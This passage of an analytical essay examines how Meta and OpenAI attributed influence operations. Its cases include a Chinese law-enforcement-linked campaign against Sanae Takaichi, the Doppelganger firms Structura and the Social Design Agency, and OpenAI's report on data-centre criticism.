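Meta published less technical detail about the American network than about the Chinese and Russian networks in the same report. For the Chinese and Russian networks, it referred readers to a detailed report with threat indicators, which are web addresses and similar traces that other investigators can search for. For the American network, it pointed to work by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, with which it had shared its findings. They had published in August 2022, almost three months before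 Meta's quarterly report with the military attribution. Meta may have published less because the network was small and outside researchers had already covered it. On this evidence, Meta still applied the same standard to naming an American institution. The quarterly report lists no authors, so its wording cannot be attributed to Nimmo personally.

The Record's headlines dropped the careful wording in both cases. *Facebook attributes fake social media campaign targeting Middle East to US military* named the institution, although the link was to individuals. The Spamouflage headline, *Chinese law enforcement linked to largest covert influence operation ever discovered*, also left out the individuals.

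### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In February 2026, OpenAI used almost the same wording when it said it had banned one ChatGPT account "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". It did not explain how it had connected that person with the police. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", the reports' term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and other opponents. OpenAI could therefore read about operations that its models had not helped to carry out.

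In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan had six elements:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
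- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing public anger at American tariffs
- spreading favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused, but at the end of October the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it. The report covered the first five elements and left out Inner Mongolia. The operators appeared to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

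In other cases, such as Rybar, OpenAI's investigators had matched text from the company's models to posts online, but here they had to match the user's descriptions. The status report listed several hashtags, including an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". The investigators found a small number of posts using the phrase, dating from late October onward, on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, an art-sharing site. The posts included memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming, and both topics fitted the plan. In November, accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic version of the phrase. One YouTube channel used both versions with the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their Japanese.

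The user is unlikely to have come across the hashtag and taken credit for someone else's campaign, as the operators of "Dark Clark" apparently did with other events. The user had set out the plan about two weeks before the posts appeared, and hardly anyone saw them. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel had more than four. The hashtag is the best evidence in the case because it shows that the user had inside knowledge of a real operation, but it does not show who employed the operators.

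Another match connected the user's reports to Spamouflage. One prompt described a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called the site a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same Chinese phrase was the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024. This match is weaker evidence than the hashtag because the site was public and OpenAI had already exposed it, so anyone could have visited and described it.

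OpenAI also found one X account that had attacked both Takaichi and Chinese dissidents. On 19 November 2025 it posted five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag. Its only previous activity had been in January, when it posted nine replies to a tweet in which Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", quoted a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and called them spies. The ChatGPT user had separately described efforts against both. A single account is weak evidence of a link, though, and Spamouflage had a history of acquiring accounts from other people, so this one could have changed owners during the ten months it was inactive.

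The rest of the evidence varied from close resemblance to no outside confirmation at all.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found elsewhere | What rests on the user's word |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign against Takaichi, with a named hashtag | The hashtag, with memes that fitted the plan | That the operation asked Japanese influencers for help and lost almost 200 accounts within days |
| A site exposing more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same phrase as its logo | That "cyber special operations" teams created it |
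| Fake death notices for the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 news report of such notices, and an X account that posted an obituary | Who was responsible |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts resembling that of one target, Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 | Who created them |
| Thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo's X account | X had restricted the account | Whether the complaints existed or caused the restriction |
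| 300 operators in one province, with similar teams in others | No match | The entire claim |
| Operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No match | The entire claim |

The user also claimed that the operations ran on more than 300 foreign platforms, used thousands of accounts and had over 100 tactics to choose from. The user may have exaggerated for superiors, but some of the figures were unflattering. According to one update, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. Someone making up successes would be unlikely to include that figure, so it makes the reports more believable as internal documents, though it does not confirm the number of staff.

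### From one account to a strategy

OpenAI concluded that the available evidence "suggests that Chinese law enforcement is implementing a strategy" to silence critics at home and abroad. It said the effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Accepting this means believing that the user really worked with the police and that the status reports described official work. The hashtag makes the reports more credible, and their references to arrests, interrogations and plain-clothes officers make a police connection more likely, though OpenAI published only its own summaries of the reports. It also means believing that the user knew what teams in other provinces were doing and that those teams were following a common strategy. None of the matches is evidence for either point, because they concern particular campaigns, which a much smaller group could have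 run.

OpenAI supported its conclusion with the American complaint and Meta's 2023 attribution. The complaint is valuable because prosecutors say they obtained internal police documents, and they allege several of the same tactics, including fake accounts and the disruption of dissidents' online meetings. Meta's attribution adds less than it seems to, because Meta never published its evidence about the police and Nimmo was the first author of its report as well as the investigator who presented OpenAI's findings to reporters.

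The sources give good reason to think that some Chinese police bodies run covert operations against critics abroad. The claim that hundreds of people run them under a shared strategy depends mainly on one user's documents. The wording "One user's reports describe a nationwide strategy" would have matched the evidence more closely.

OpenAI wrote that it "cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims", because some would require data that only social media platforms have and others concerned events offline. It also said that the resemblance in the Jie Lijian case did not allow it to attribute the X account to a specific operation. But the report's conclusion refers to "a clear and consistent picture of Chinese law enforcement's approach". Nimmo was less guarded in speech than the report, which said the effort "appears to be" large-scale. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT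 to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* quotes him as saying that the operations "are large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

OpenAI said only that the account was linked to an individual associated with law enforcement, which could include a contractor. Journalists then made stronger claims. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* noted that there was evidence of only a single account, but stated in its summary that a law enforcement agency had uploaded the reports. Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) called the user a Chinese official.

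The day after OpenAI published its report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was unfamiliar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", Savov reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. A day later, she rejected the allegations as completely groundless, according to Adnkronos. Neither news report quotes her on the hashtag, the website or the X account. The ministry would probably have denied OpenAI's claim whether or not the police were involved, so the denial does little to show whether the claim is true.

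## When do the reports name a company?

Nimmo's teams have named private companies more readily than police units or intelligence agencies. In the August 2023 report that referred only to "Chinese law enforcement", Nimmo and colleagues linked a Turkish network to four named social media agencies: VOMM Creative, Skala Medya, TMSC Media and Bin945 Creative Works. They also named two Russian firms, Structura National Technologies and the Social Design Agency, as being behind Doppelganger, an operation known for its fake copies of Western news sites. Doppelganger is the best test of Meta's judgement because governments and journalists have since published their own evidence about both firms.

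### Exposure without a name

Meta exposed the network on 27 September 2022. In *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China*, Nimmo and Torrey (2022) described more than 60 websites that imitated Der Spiegel, The Guardian and other European outlets. One fake Guardian article accused Ukraine of staging the murder of civilians in Bucha. It carried a real journalist's photo and the timestamp of one of that journalist's articles, and the operators had registered the web address the same day. Meta removed 1,633 Facebook accounts and 703 Pages, and counted about $105,000 in ad spending.

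Nimmo and Torrey stated without qualification that the network originated in Russia, but they did not say who ran it. The public evidence for Russia was thin. The articles praised Russia and attacked Ukraine, and the Facebook Pages of Russian diplomatic missions in five countries shared links to one of the network's own news brands, Reliable Recent News. Diplomats may share anything that suits their government, so the links do not show that they controlled the site. Nothing in the operators' methods pointed to Russia, and Nimmo and Torrey called the copying of news sites "remarkably similar" to the work of Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation that the research group Citizen Lab had exposed in 2019. They presumably had account data that outweighed the resemblance.

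### The two firms

Eleven weeks later, on 15 December, Meta named the companies. Nimmo and David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, wrote in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) that Meta had been "able to attribute" the network to Structura and the Social Design Agency. Meta described Structura as an information technology firm and the Social Design Agency as a marketing and political consulting firm in a note it added the same day to the September announcement, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022).

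Neither text gave any evidence. Readers could not tell what Meta had learned since September, which firm had done what, or how sure Meta was. The names may have come from the ads, since somebody had paid for them in dollars and euros and payment records can lead to a company, but this is a guess. They could equally have come from login data or an outside tip.

In August 2023, Nimmo and colleagues wrote that Meta had shared its research, including the attribution to both firms, so that others could act too. Meta had banned the firms from its services, but it could not close their websites or stop them from using other platforms. A bank, a web host or a government can act against a named company far more easily than against "a network from Russia".

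### How far later evidence confirmed the names

EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022) lists the main confirmations. The Brussels group, which named the operation, kept updating this collection of research until 2026. Some of these confirmations were more independent of Meta than others.

| Date | Who | What they added | Independence from Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | VIGINUM, the French agency that counters foreign digital interference | Confirmed both firms | Uncertain, because Meta had shared findings with France |
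| July 2023 | European Union | Sanctions on both firms and some of the people running them | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| March 2024 | US Treasury | Sanctions, and a claim about who directed the work | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| April 2024 | Washington Post | Structura's working documents | Strong |
| September 2024 | US Justice Department | An affidavit on the operation's organisation, goals and methods | Strong |
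| September 2024 | VSquare, Süddeutsche Zeitung and other media | Leaked Social Design Agency files | Strong |

The sanctions may partly repeat Meta's own finding rather than confirm it separately. According to Meta's May 2024 report, the company had been sharing what it knew about Doppelganger since 2022 with officials in the United States, France and Germany, and with the European Commission. A government that acts on Meta's information confirms it only if it also has its own evidence. The French and American governments seem to have had some, since Meta credited both in its February 2025 report with "adding new elements to the attribution".

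The internal documents are better evidence. Structura's papers included weekly reports on the operation's performance, with dashboards that tracked its themes and audience on Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok. An uninvolved company would have had no reason to keep such records. The leaked files provide similar evidence about the Social Design Agency. The affidavit, which prosecutors filed to seize 32 web domains, also drew on internal company documents, so the two sources may overlap. But neither depended on Meta's account data, and together they leave little doubt that Meta named the right companies.

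The files are less reliable as evidence of what the firms achieved. Nimmo and colleagues warned in 2023 that such companies have an interest in exaggerating their results to clients. EU DisinfoLab likewise advises caution about the operation's impact.

Meta's list of names was also incomplete. By 2025, Meta was describing Doppelganger as the apparent work of "multiple groups of operators" and had reported links to people associated with MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue pointed to another Russian company, Argon Labs, that might have taken part. The Justice Department also named ANO Dialog, a state-linked non-profit. EU DisinfoLab has found no verifiable evidence that one centre coordinates Doppelganger and all the similar Russian campaigns. It is therefore safest to read Meta's 2022 statement to mean only that the two firms took part.

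### Who directed the firms?

The reports Nimmo co-wrote at Meta named no client. In February 2023, Meta said the operators were "likely paid" and that private firms can give their sponsors plausible deniability. In August, Nimmo and colleagues referred to the "ultimate client(s)", which left open whether there was more than one. Identifying a firm that sells influence does not identify its client, because the firm may work for anyone. Nimmo and Agranovich's review of 2022, for example, mentioned a Mexican network that had supported two rivals for the same office.

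The claim about the Kremlin came from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024), a press release of 20 March. The Treasury named Ilya Gambashidze, founder of the Social Design Agency, and Nikolai Tupikin, owner and chief executive of Structura. It said both had been involved in a campaign "at the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration", the office that serves Vladimir Putin.

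Two months later, Meta used those words twice in its May 2024 report, both times in quotation marks and with a link to the Treasury's release. The quotation marks show that Meta was relying on the Treasury's finding rather than announcing its own. But the sentences did not mention the Treasury, so a reader who didn't follow the link could not tell whom Meta was quoting. Nimmo had left for OpenAI in February and was not among the report's five authors.

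CyberScoop's *Russian influence op keeps trying but struggles to win hearts and minds* (2024) dropped this distinction when it reported that Meta had previously identified the two companies as contractors working on behalf of the Russian government. Meta had identified the companies in 2022 but did not say then whom they worked for.

The September 2024 affidavit went further than the Treasury's release, alleging that the firms and ANO Dialog worked under the direction and control of the presidential administration, in particular Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff. The allegation has not been tested at trial, but prosecutors had planning documents from inside the operation to support it.

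Meta named the firms seven months before any government sanctioned them, but repeated the claim about the Kremlin only after a government had made it. This fits the distinction Facebook made in 2018 between the group that runs an operation and its sponsor.

### Doppelganger in 2026

Meta published its reports of May 2024, February 2025 and August 2026 after Nimmo left, so they show how the company's practice developed but aren't evidence of his views. In the August 2026 report, Meta said Doppelganger's activity on its services stopped in late January and resumed in March. The operators then targeted Hungary before its election, and by late May they had gone back to targeting France and Germany. They still bought crude ads, and Meta said it blocked most of them before anyone saw them.

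Meta now treats Doppelganger as one of several campaigns by the same organisations. It connected the Social Design Agency with a small network that promoted supposedly local news brands in the EU and Ukraine. It attributed two other campaigns to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019. One supported the "Strong Armenia" party before Armenia's June 2026 election. The other used opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova and elsewhere, and Meta named Yus-Media, a Russian public relations firm, as a partner.

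Meta cited the Justice Department for ANO Dialog's part in Doppelganger itself and added two observations. Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had used the same contractor, and both sent users through chains of redirected links. Neither would prove much alone, since a contractor can have several customers and redirects are common, but Meta had not published even this much evidence for the two firms in 2022.

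Outside researchers still name the original companies. In *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), the American security firm Alethea describes Doppelganger as run by the Social Design Agency and Structura. The firm expressed "high confidence" in October that the operation was targeting the US midterm elections.

### Other firms, named and unnamed

Meta's May 2024 report also linked a network to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The network's fake accounts posed as Jewish students and African Americans, among others, and commented on the war in Gaza. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a letter demanding that it stop. Meta did not describe the links between the network and the firm, but DFRLab had independently documented part of the activity. OpenAI named STOIC the same month. In June 2025, OpenAI named Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, in connection with comments praising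 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

Outsiders could partly follow the evidence OpenAI used to name Rybar in February 2026, because text from OpenAI's models had appeared in posts under Rybar's own brand. Publishing on a channel normally requires the cooperation of whoever controls it. The match does not show whether the ChatGPT user was an employee or a freelancer, but OpenAI could name Rybar without settling that question because Rybar is a public brand.

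OpenAI named no company in three other cases: "Stop News", "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian campaign in its October 2026 report.

Lack of evidence is enough to explain why OpenAI didn't name a company behind "Stop News" or "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI had worked out what kind of business was probably involved, but thousands of businesses fit such a description. Meta has had similar cases, some of which were solved later. In October 2020 it removed a network aimed at Afghanistan without saying who ran it. When the operators tried to return three years later, Meta connected both attempts to Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, as Nimmo and colleagues reported in November 2023.

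The lack of a company name in "Data Center Bandwagon" is harder to explain. OpenAI knew, or thought it knew, the company's line of business, its type of customer and the team involved. Perhaps the users had described their employer without naming it. Or OpenAI may have had a name but not been confident enough to print it, or feared a lawsuit or retaliation. These explanations are all inferences.

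Legal risk alone seems unlikely to explain why a report leaves a company unnamed. STOIC could have sued in an Israeli court, and OpenAI and Meta both named it anyway. In its February 2025 report, Meta named Digited Consulting, a firm in Benin, and said it was "likely working on behalf of an unknown client". The same report linked a Ghanaian election campaign to DigitSol, a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates, after OpenAI had shared information about a small part of the activity. But Meta does not name every firm it suspects. In August 2026 it described an Israeli influence-for-hire network with more than 1,000 Instagram accounts, but mentioned only "individuals based in Israel". Meta had named STOIC, an Israeli firm, two years earlier, so a policy of sparing Israeli companies would not explain the omission. Meta may have had weaker evidence this time, but it did not say so.

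Publicity may also help such firms, which is an argument against naming them at all. Meta warned in May 2024 that Doppelganger's operators might use their notoriety to seem more effective than they are and to justify their budgets to clients. A company that sells covert influence may welcome a report calling its campaign Russia's most persistent operation. The benefits of naming Structura and the Social Design Agency probably outweighed this risk, since sanctions require a named target.

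### OpenAI and the data centres

Nimmo's employers usually have some interest in how readers interpret their findings. Meta, for example, sold ads to Doppelganger's operators, and it benefits if people believe the ads achieved little. The conflict of interest is greatest in OpenAI's June 2026 report, in which the company attributed some online criticism of American data centres to operators in China. OpenAI needs those data centres to train and run its models, and local opposition can delay or stop their construction.

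People can accept that the operation was real and still criticise OpenAI, which decides which of its many investigations to publish and how prominently. By publishing a report on Chinese interference in debates about AI, it gave developers and politicians a way to dismiss residents who worry about what data centres will do to electricity prices, water or noise. Those residents cannot inspect the prompts or account data, and they have no comparable means of exposing covert campaigns in favour of data centres. The report's claims about X accounts that had attacked OpenAI went further beyond its evidence than any of its other claims.

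OpenAI anticipated part of this objection by saying that the debate over data centres was legitimate and that the Chinese campaign had little reach. A company trying to discredit its opponents would have more to gain from claiming that the campaign was large and had shaped public opinion. And if hardly anyone saw the posts, the operators cannot be responsible for much of the opposition to data centres.

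Nimmo had described this danger before he joined OpenAI. In the November 2023 report, he and his colleagues noted that Chinese operators were copying genuine partisan posts word for word, and warned that content alone cannot show whether an account belongs to an operation. They added that labelling genuine political comment as fake can stifle real debate. By that standard, repeating one of the campaign's arguments about data centres is no sign that a Facebook user is Chinese, paid or deceived.

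OpenAI's interest matters most in the attribution, and the disclaimers do not help a reader check it. Meta published no evidence for its attribution of Doppelganger either, but it named two companies, and within two years journalists and prosecutors had found those companies' own documents. Nobody can do the same for an unnamed technology company with unnamed provincial clients. If OpenAI could not safely publish the name, it could have shown its evidence to an independent researcher with no stake in data centres and published that person's verdict.
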